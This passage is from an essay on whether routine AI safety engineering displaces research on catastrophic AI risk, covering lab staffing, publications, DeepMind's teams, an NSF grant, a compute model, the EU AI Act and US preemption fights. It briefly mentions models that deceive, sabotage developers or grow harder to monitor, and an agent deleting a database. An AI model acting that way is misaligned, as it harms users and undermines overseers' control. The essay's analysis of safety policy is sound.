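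Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who seemed to do safety work. Its estimate could be too low, because it must have missed staff who don't describe their work online, or too high, because it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low, but none offered another. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Even if Glass.ai had found only half of the safety staff, the share across the four companies would be below 7%.

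The estimate doesn't separate work on accidents from work on catastrophic risk, so either could make up most of the 373. According to Mint, Glass.ai looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. Someone who tests how a chatbot talks to distressed teenagers therefore counts the same as someone who studies whether a model could sabotage its own developers. The estimate also covers a single moment, so it can't show whether people move between the two kinds of work.

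It does show how few specialists there are, which matters for the separate-budgets argument. A company that wants 40 more people on everyday accidents can choose from thousands of employees, of whom perhaps a hundred specialise in safety. Whether it needs the specialists depends on the fault. Any competent infrastructure engineer can add a confirmation step before a database deletion, as PocketOS needed. To stop a model flattering its users, the company has to change how it trains the model, and the people who know most about that may be the same people who would otherwise study deception. Fixing a model's behaviour is therefore more likely than fixing the software around it to take people away from work on catastrophic risk.

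Hiring figures suggest that both kinds of safety work compete mainly with sales for staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the companies' open jobs in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research of all kinds made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. A job posting is only a plan, and one listing can lead to ten hires or none. But if a safety team at either company didn't get the posts it asked for in 2026, those posts more likely went to sales than to a team working on everyday accidents.

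Some of the sales jobs may include accident-focused work. Denain and Hutcheson found that 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's were for technical staff who help customers put AI to use. An engineer who spends a month making an agent reliable enough for a bank is preventing accidents, though Glass.ai would probably not have counted that engineer as safety staff. The bank's fees presumably cover the salary. The separate-budgets argument is most convincing for this kind of work. There may be a lot of it, but nobody has measured how much.

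Financial accounts are no more help. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, has categories for research and development computing, other computing, staff, and everything else, but none for safety. For Anthropic, the data don't even allow a separate figure for staff.

### Counting the publications

A company's publications offer another way to estimate its priorities. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities, or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety research over time.

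Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall at Anthropic the biggest surprise in the data. He thought Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, but he acknowledged that its product teams might have begun to publish more.

The method is too rough to support much of this. A title can mislead, and a two-page announcement counts as much as a year's research. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year, so reclassifying one post changes a category's share for an average year by about six percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap.

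A more serious fault is that the sample omits Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* noticed that many of the company's safety posts appear only there. If Anthropic came to use that blog more, the omission could have produced the whole decline. Finke replied that he would have to make a second version. Another reader pointed out that companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable but are often happy to publish safety work. If so, published work overstates safety's share of what their researchers do. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share of its papers but doesn't show how it divides its work on language models.

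Like Glass.ai, Finke used one category for all safety work, so a paper on medical errors and a paper on sabotage would both raise a company's score. Dividing the category would also require settling a dispute over what counts as catastrophic-risk research. One reader claimed that no company was working on safety in a way that could prevent human extinction. If that is right, the sample contained no catastrophic-risk research for other safety work to displace.

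Neither count can therefore support or refute the separate-budgets argument. How one company assigns the two jobs, and why it has changed the arrangement, is more useful evidence.

### Google DeepMind's division of the work

Google DeepMind has a team for catastrophic risk, separate from the teams that build its Gemini models. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes it as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk. One part of the team studied alignment, including ways to supervise very capable systems and to understand what happens inside them. The other part, Frontier Safety, worked on the dangers of the company's most advanced models.

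For years the alignment researchers deliberately stayed away from Gemini's immediate problems. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that such problems "consumed a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks". In terms of the earlier formula, the team feared that product work would take its researchers' time (a high d) and help little against catastrophe (a low s). This is the displacement argument, which company teams rarely use to explain their own choices. The team seems to have thought that the two budgets would not stay separate without deliberate effort.

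The team has since changed its approach, and a fairly new group called Deep Alignment now works closely with the Gemini teams and tries to get its methods into the models that Google sells. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for this. They think today's models probably resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so methods that work now have a good chance of working on those too. Choices made now may also be hard to reverse. And if progress is very fast, a Gemini model released soon could do the research that leads to much more powerful systems, in which case that is the model they need to align.

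Whether this counts as displacement depends on what the researchers work on after they move. If ten of them leave long-term theory for Gemini, all ten come from catastrophic-risk work, so d is 1. The move then helps only if s is greater than 1, meaning that a year on Gemini does more to prevent catastrophe than a year of theory. Work on fake discount fares clearly would not meet that condition. The projects the group has described, such as finding out which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties, quite possibly would, especially if the team is right about how soon these models will matter. Shah and Farquhar say the group thinks hard about which projects will carry over to future systems. A team under pressure to fix each week's customer complaints would find this much harder.

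Some resources have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024, Google's AGI safety team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. By 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, a "huge number" of teams across Google shared that work. Google's security staff helped build monitoring systems for the company's internal AI agents. The AGI safety team also helped add probes to Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and adding them required changes to many parts of the company's infrastructure. A small research team could hardly have made those changes alone, so contact with the product side probably gave the team help it could not have hired.

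This is evidence that the two kinds of work support each other, and it comes from people who work on existential risk. But they were describing their own achievements in a post that also invited job applications. They gave no staff numbers, so a reader can't tell how many hours the team spent on Gemini or what it gave up to do so.

The post also shows how easily practical work can attract researchers. Shah and Farquhar write that a project to test a model's alignment is usually either important or tractable, but rarely both. Using one AI system to automatically audit another is very tractable, but they find it unclear whether this matters for existential safety. Tests that a deceptive model could not fool would be very important, but they seem very hard to build. The team has nevertheless developed its own automated auditing tool, Gram, which focuses on sabotage. Researchers who want results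 have reasons to choose the easier problem even when no product manager asks them to.

### A grant programme for safe learning systems

The argument for separate budgets has to be different for grants, because product revenue doesn't pay for them. A charity or public agency usually has a fixed sum, so money it gives to one applicant can't go to another. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, opened a programme that combined public and charitable money for AI safety.

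NSF's 2023 call for applications, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that include machine learning. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, and the Good Ventures foundation. Universities and similar institutions could compete in each of two rounds for up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million.

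The NSF call's stated aims covered both kinds of safety work. NSF wanted systems that would cope with extreme events and unfamiliar conditions in areas such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars. It also wanted ways to discover silent failures, including a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many people mean by misalignment. The call mentioned methods for examining a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

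The NSF programme also had a rule against something like safetywashing. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. NSF wrote this rule more than a year before Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The programme's exclusion of research on securing systems against adversaries was less helpful for catastrophic risk, because it ruled out much of the work on stopping malicious users.

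NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Its short descriptions allow a rough classification:

- Five projects concern autonomous systems or power grids. The University of Virginia, for example, is testing self-driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and Princeton is developing a supervisor that can step in when a robot is about to do something unsafe.
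- Four develop general methods. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, researchers are working on ways to detect data unlike anything a system met in training.
- Two concern AI that generates text or other sequences. A Harvard project covers generative AI safety "near and long term", with checks meant to keep systems like ChatGPT from straying from their intended behaviour. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aims to reduce unexpected failures and bias.

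None of the 11 descriptions mentions loss of human control over advanced AI or biological weapons, though Harvard's comes closest. Most of the others appear to describe work on accidents involving machines that already exist or soon will. However, a method that prevents rare failures in a power grid could also prevent a disaster unrelated to misaligned AI. The descriptions are only a few sentences each in a press release, so they may leave out the parts of a project most relevant to future systems.

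Some of the programme's money came from a budget for catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for it and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The argument that the two kinds of safety work have separate budgets is weakest for a grant like this.

The grant may still have been a good use of the money, because $5 million helped to launch a $20 million programme. Suppose all of the programme was accident-focused, the other $15 million came from public funds for ordinary science, and the $5 million would otherwise have paid for dedicated research on catastrophe. If the programme would not have existed without the grant, A is $20 million and d is 5/20, or 0.25. With a carry-over of 0.3, the gain equals $1 million of dedicated research. But if NSF would have spent its $15 million on the same projects anyway, the grant added only $5 million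 of work, so A is $5 million and d is 1. The same carry-over then gives a loss of $3.5 million.

So the result depends on what NSF would have done alone, which we can't tell from its announcements. It also depends on effects that take years to appear. The call was meant to create a community of researchers. A doctoral student who learns to verify robots on one of these awards might later apply the same methods to more dangerous systems, or might go to work for a carmaker. An evaluation of the programme could track what the students go on to do.

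But the separate-budgets argument holds for most of the $20 million. Public money for research on self-driving cars and power grids was never likely to go to studies of superintelligence, so a critic who wants more such studies has little reason to count that spending as a loss.

### A model of who gives up computing power

Within a company, computing power may be the resource that teams share most directly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of how a company might divide computing power between research and customers. Gan filled in the model's equations with assumed or borrowed numbers, so its results depend on those numbers and don't describe what any company has done.

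The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at everything that matters for research. A company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If it keeps this split, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tried 25%.

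More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Two formulas determine what customers would lose and what safety would gain. The value of the service that customers receive rises with the square root of their share of compute, so the first cuts hurt them least. Safety researchers accumulate knowledge at this speed, compared with the starting point:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share of compute / 5%).

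The first half of this needs no extra compute, because people learn some things just by studying models in use. The second half has diminishing returns.

Gan then lets a regulator take away at most 11.5% of the value that customers would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share can fall from 45% to about 35.2%, since √(35.2/45) is roughly 0.885. Safety's share rises by the difference, to 14.8%. The formula then gives a learning speed of 1.36, so almost three times as much compute makes safety research only 36% faster. That still reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If the company uses most of the extra safety compute early, when it has fewer chips and weaker models to offer customers, the probability falls to 51%.

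Taking compute from capability research instead delays the dangerous models, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for each one. But people also spend longer exposed to the models already running, and customers wait longer for better ones. When capability research ends, its chips become available for other uses. If customers can use them at once, they lose a lot with each month of delay, and taking the compute for safety work from customers now does less harm. If they can't, they lose little from the delay, and the compute should come from capability research.

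| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capability research pays | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The last row shows the best fixed policy if customers could never use more than 45% of the compute. In the baseline, it is better to take compute from customers than from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of it after the 18 months. Below that share, the reverse is true.

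That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It can rise above 100% if the value of the service levels off faster than a square root, or if capability research initially takes more than about 64% of compute. Capability research should then give up the compute however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement, a financial disclosure, that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, the model implies that capability research should slow. But the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the true research share may be lower.

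The model assumes that budgets are shared, so it can't be used to test whether they are. In the model, the company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, so whatever one use gains, another loses. Anthropic's statement is better evidence. As Gan quotes it, the company treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded supply. Anthropic buys most of this compute well in advance, so over a few months a chip used for one purpose is unavailable for another, but over several years the company can order more.

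Even with a shared pool, accident-focused work may displace little catastrophic-risk research, depending on which uses lose compute. Gan's only safety category is research that makes a loss of control less likely, so accident-focused work has no category of its own. Suppose it needs another 2% of the company's compute. If managers take this from every use in proportion, 5% of it comes from catastrophic-risk research, which is 0.1% of the company's compute, and d is 0.05. If they take it all from serving customers, that service loses about 2% of its value and d is zero. If they regard accidents as a safety matter and take it all from the safety team, that team's share falls from 5% to 3%, its learning slows by 11% under the formula above, and d is 1.

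The same amount of accident work, drawing on the same pool, can therefore displace catastrophic-risk work one for one or displace almost nothing, depending on whether managers treat "safety" as a single budget item.

### Where budgets are likely to be shared

Routine safety engineering and research on catastrophic risk probably have separate budgets. Product revenue pays the people who limit access keys, back up databases and adapt agents for particular customers, and these people are numerous and easy to hire. Much public research on robots and vehicles is also funded separately. An engineer who leaves one of these jobs is very unlikely to take up research on deceptive models.

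More revenue doesn't quickly produce more senior researchers who understand both how to train a large model and how that training can go wrong. These researchers are useful for work on both sycophancy and sabotage. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team once avoided working on Gemini's problems because such researchers were scarce. A company can attract more of them by raising salaries, but hiring them from another organisation's catastrophic-risk team doesn't increase the total number.

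Management time is perhaps the scarcest resource, because hiring does little to increase it. This is a particular worry at OpenAI, where one head of safety may now have to deal with both everyday failures and catastrophic risks. Anthropic replied to Olson that safety is part of every key team's work, but that arrangement also divides managers' attention, since each team has a product to finish. There are no public figures on how executives divide their time, so this argument rests on how organisations generally work.

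Compute falls somewhere between these, and a company's rules may decide how much displacement occurs. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Such a rule could keep catastrophic-risk work from losing compute to sales and capability research. But if it required 10% for "safety" without defining the word, a company could comply by running more everyday tests on its chatbot, which it needed to do anyway. Catastrophic-risk researchers would then have to compete with that testing for compute within the quota.

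## The EU AI Act: product rules and systemic-risk rules in one law

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for AI products and another for systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main product rules but not the systemic-risk rules. Anyone who thinks that product rules crowd out rules against catastrophe would have expected the EU to postpone the systemic-risk rules instead.

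### A product-safety law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021. The proposal followed EU law on goods such as toys and lifts, which requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe for its intended use before selling it. A company's duties therefore depended on what its AI system was for. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set out four levels of risk in its slides for a webinar for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2025). From the highest level to the lowest, the act bans social scoring, regulates AI in employment and medical devices, requires some chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and leaves spam filters unregulated.

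A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can filter spam, rank job applicants and answer questions about viruses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and its rise fuelled their debate, according to Practice Source's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact*. A year later, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. The compromise of December 2023 put these models in a separate chapter, outside the four risk levels.

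This history somewhat supports the view that product regulation helps catastrophic-risk regulation. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU was already negotiating a bill, so lawmakers could add a chapter to it. A new bill might have taken years, as this one did. The displacement rate for lawmakers' time in the earlier formula may therefore have been negative. But without the product bill, ChatGPT might have prompted a law devoted to powerful models, perhaps with stricter rules.

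### The two tracks

| | High-risk uses | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI for listed purposes | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers them | The system's purpose | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision |
| Main duties | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, allow human oversight | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
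| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The high-risk list includes AI systems used in recruitment, credit checks, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Some organisations will also have to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before using them.

The compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model, not on what people use it for. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is over. A developer can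 try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Commitment 8 bears directly on displacement. As the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, a company must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks, and give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

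OpenAI has signed the Code. If the commitment had existed in 2023, the Superalignment team could perhaps have cited it when managers refused its requests for compute. It would have been a weak argument, because "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount and the team studied systems that did not yet exist. But the commitment specifically covers systemic risk, so a company can't meet it by paying only for tests of everyday chatbot failures.

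### Which risks the Code covers

Everyday and catastrophic harms competed directly for inclusion in the Code. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the Code no longer guarantees that discrimination will be among them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* nevertheless mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the four.

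The decision gave less priority to discrimination, the more ordinary harm. One could defend it by arguing that discrimination mostly happens when someone uses a model to choose employees or borrowers, which the high-risk rules cover, but that defence is weaker now that the EU has postponed those rules.

### Why the product rules slipped

The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk duties were due to apply that August. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Six days after the package took effect, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of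 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not affect these powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

These dates contradict a simple version of the displacement claim, in which lawmakers deal with product rules first and catastrophic risk gets whatever attention is left. They don't show that lawmakers cared more about catastrophe. The official reasons for the delay were late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, needs to know how accurate the software must be and how to test it, but the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had not finished writing those details. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's original proposal, which tied the delay to the standards. The final law has fixed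 dates instead.

The systemic-risk rules avoided this problem because developers could use the Code in the meantime. Mostly different people wrote the Code and the standards, so neither project is likely to have delayed the other much.

Cost probably mattered too. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, insurers and manufacturers across Europe, whereas only a few developers train models above the compute threshold. According to the headline and summary of Stan (2026), *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, Siemens helped roll back the act a few weeks before the Commission made the company's chair an AI envoy. Siemens makes industrial equipment, so it presumably had more to fear from rules on products than from rules on the largest models. One company is weak evidence, though, and some developers also resisted the rules on the largest models. Meta refused to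 sign the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it found the chapters on copyright and transparency harder to accept than the one on catastrophic risk.

Some product rules also moved faster. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the systemic-risk rules. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban protects obvious victims and costs most companies nothing,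 while the rules on recruitment software would have imposed costs on many companies.

So the timetable seems to reflect cost and readiness more than any preference between everyday and catastrophic harm. Lawmakers spent time on the product rules twice, first to pass them and then to postpone them. But the Omnibus was meant to lighten companies' duties, so they would probably not have spent the time on stricter rules for powerful models instead.

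The delay may even have weakened protection against disasters. The Act classifies an AI system that helps run a power grid as high-risk. The duties to keep logs and allow human oversight, which now start sixteen months later, could limit the damage if such a system failed or was attacked.

### One office, two units

The product rules and the systemic-risk rules could most easily compete for staff in the AI Office. In July 2026 the office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other reports put the safety unit at 36 or 37. The safety unit oversees the most capable models, so the staff who deal with catastrophic risk slightly outnumber those in the unit closest to ordinary product regulation.

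National authorities handle most AI systems, so much product enforcement also has separate staff. But the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. ChatGPT is one such system, so the same office can receive both complaints about a chatbot that millions of people use and evidence that its model might escape control.

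The safety unit's staffing problems began long before product enforcement could have caused them. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, attributes the problems to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. The office was offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while top AI companies paid some technical staff more than a million. It could hire only EU citizens, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 people by then, recruits from almost anywhere. Cutting the compliance unit would not have solved any of this, since employing fewer lawyers would not make machine-learning researchers willing to accept the salary.

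The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027 if the EU budget allows it, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. An even split would bring the safety unit to about 58 people. If complaints under the new ban led managers to put 30 of the new posts in compliance, the safety unit would reach only about 48, a displacement of ten posts.

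Either outcome would fall far short of what some critics want. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units combined.

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office was therefore working on copyright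 and catastrophic risk at the same time, though the number of requests doesn't show how much staff time went to each issue.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, answering a question about OpenAI's agents, said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

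*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. The Commission asked how many safety incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. On 2 December, when the ban on sexual images took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps.

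Requests for information come before formal proceedings, so these steps don't yet show whether the Commission would order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

### Too thin, or a distraction?

Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the systemic-risk rules leave too much to the companies, because developers still partly define what compliance means. They take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't make them disclose these as choices. She proposes a public list of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

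Her criticism suggests that a report can comply with the law and still give false assurance. A developer could test for sabotage, stop after a week because it has found nothing, and file a report that satisfies the Code. Even if the report is honest, readers might take it as stronger evidence than a week of testing can provide. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups similarly object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself. The Commission plans its own capacity to evaluate advanced models, which Hunton's *European Commission Unveils Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* says should begin work in 2027.

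Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has the opposite worry, that a focus on catastrophic risk could draw enforcement away from other risks. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, she urges the Commission to resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She says it should consider the full range of risks and not let headlines steer enforcement. She isn't asking it to drop the systemic-risk rules.

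Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

Touzet's advice makes sense for the safety unit, since no national authority is mainly responsible for those models. Lázaro Cabrera's concern applies better to the AI Office as a whole, and is most pressing until December 2027. Before then, someone unfairly rejected by a recruitment system can still rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, but not on the AI Act's main high-risk duties.

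## United States legislation: child-safety and catastrophic-risk groups as allies and rivals

The EU put its product rules and its systemic-risk rules into one law, whereas US states have mostly passed separate laws on each subject. Since 2025, the main national argument has been about whether the federal government should preempt, or override, those state laws. Child-safety groups and catastrophic-risk groups could both lose laws they wanted to keep, so their behaviour is a good test of the claim that work on visible harms wins allies for measures against catastrophe.

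No one lobbies over ordinary AI accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's database. This section therefore uses child safety as a proxy for accident-focused work, since it is probably the largest organised cause concerned with visible harms from AI products. Child safety has more political influence than accident-focused work, because grieving parents move legislators in a way that a company that has lost its database can't. If child safety doesn't help pass catastrophic-risk measures, ordinary reliability work is unlikely to.

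### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models and systems, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. It would have blocked state AI laws about chatbots and bioweapons alike, without putting federal rules in their place.

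Child-safety groups, trade unions, AI safety groups, state attorneys general and some Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the important figure in the Senate. She had worked for years on children's online safety and also wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. At the end of June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety, provided the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

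The compromise lasted about a day. Critics pointed out that almost any useful child-safety law puts some burden on AI companies, which could therefore have challenged the exemption in court. Blackburn withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections for children before it stopped the states from acting. She then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

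Catastrophic-risk groups got what they wanted, but this was less of a coalition victory than it looks. The Senate's leading child-safety advocate had first accepted a deal that would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk for five years, with an exemption to protect children. She withdrew because the exemption was too weak, and she might well have kept to the deal if it had been more reliable.

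The 99 votes to remove the moratorium are also a poor measure of how many senators would have defended a state bioweapon law. Cruz himself voted to remove it, since its supporters had little reason to go on record for a provision that was about to lose.

The moratorium's opponents were also only partly allied. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, says he thinks the main AI safety groups chose to commit themselves to an "almost impossibly broad" alliance against it that included child-safety groups, unions and populists. Attorneys general and governors had a different reason to oppose the moratorium, which would have taken away their own states' powers. They would probably have fought a ten-year ban on state laws about almost anything.

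### Two California laws

With the moratorium gone, California passed one law on catastrophic risk and another on child safety in the same session. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also regularly remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

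Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Steve Padilla wrote SB 243. Both are Democratic state senators, but their bills drew different outside supporters. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, campaigned for Padilla's bill. The sponsors of Wiener's bill included Encode, a youth-led group that also works on harms to young people, so at least one organisation had an interest in both child safety and catastrophic risk.

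SB 243, the chatbot bill, and SB 53 both passed both houses by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025. Nothing suggests that either bill reduced support for the other. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so passing one AI bill doesn't prevent it from passing another. Probably almost none of the time lawmakers spent on SB 243 would otherwise have gone to SB 53. There is just as little sign that SB 243 helped SB 53, which had more votes than it needed.

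The trade-offs were between milder and stricter bills on the same subject. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024 and later signed the milder SB 53. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. Even if a governor is willing to sign only a limited number of laws that annoy the AI industry, SB 243 didn't take the place of a law on catastrophic risk, because Newsom had already signed SB 53.

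### Exemptions for children

Republicans tried preemption again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some of them wanted a compromise that would let states keep protecting children or preventing fraud. Trump seemed unlikely to soften his opposition to AI safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. Critics of a broad movement fear this kind of compromise, in which lawmakers keep protections against visible harms but give up rules on catastrophic risk. It didn't happen then, because Republicans dropped the whole provision.

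Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The order also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except on certain subjects, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Catastrophic risk was not on the list. The exemptions limited only what officials could propose to Congress and did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Still, they show which laws the White House thought were too politically risky to attack in Congress. The inclusion of data centres suggests that the White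 House chose the exemptions more to win votes than because it thought some harms were worse than others.

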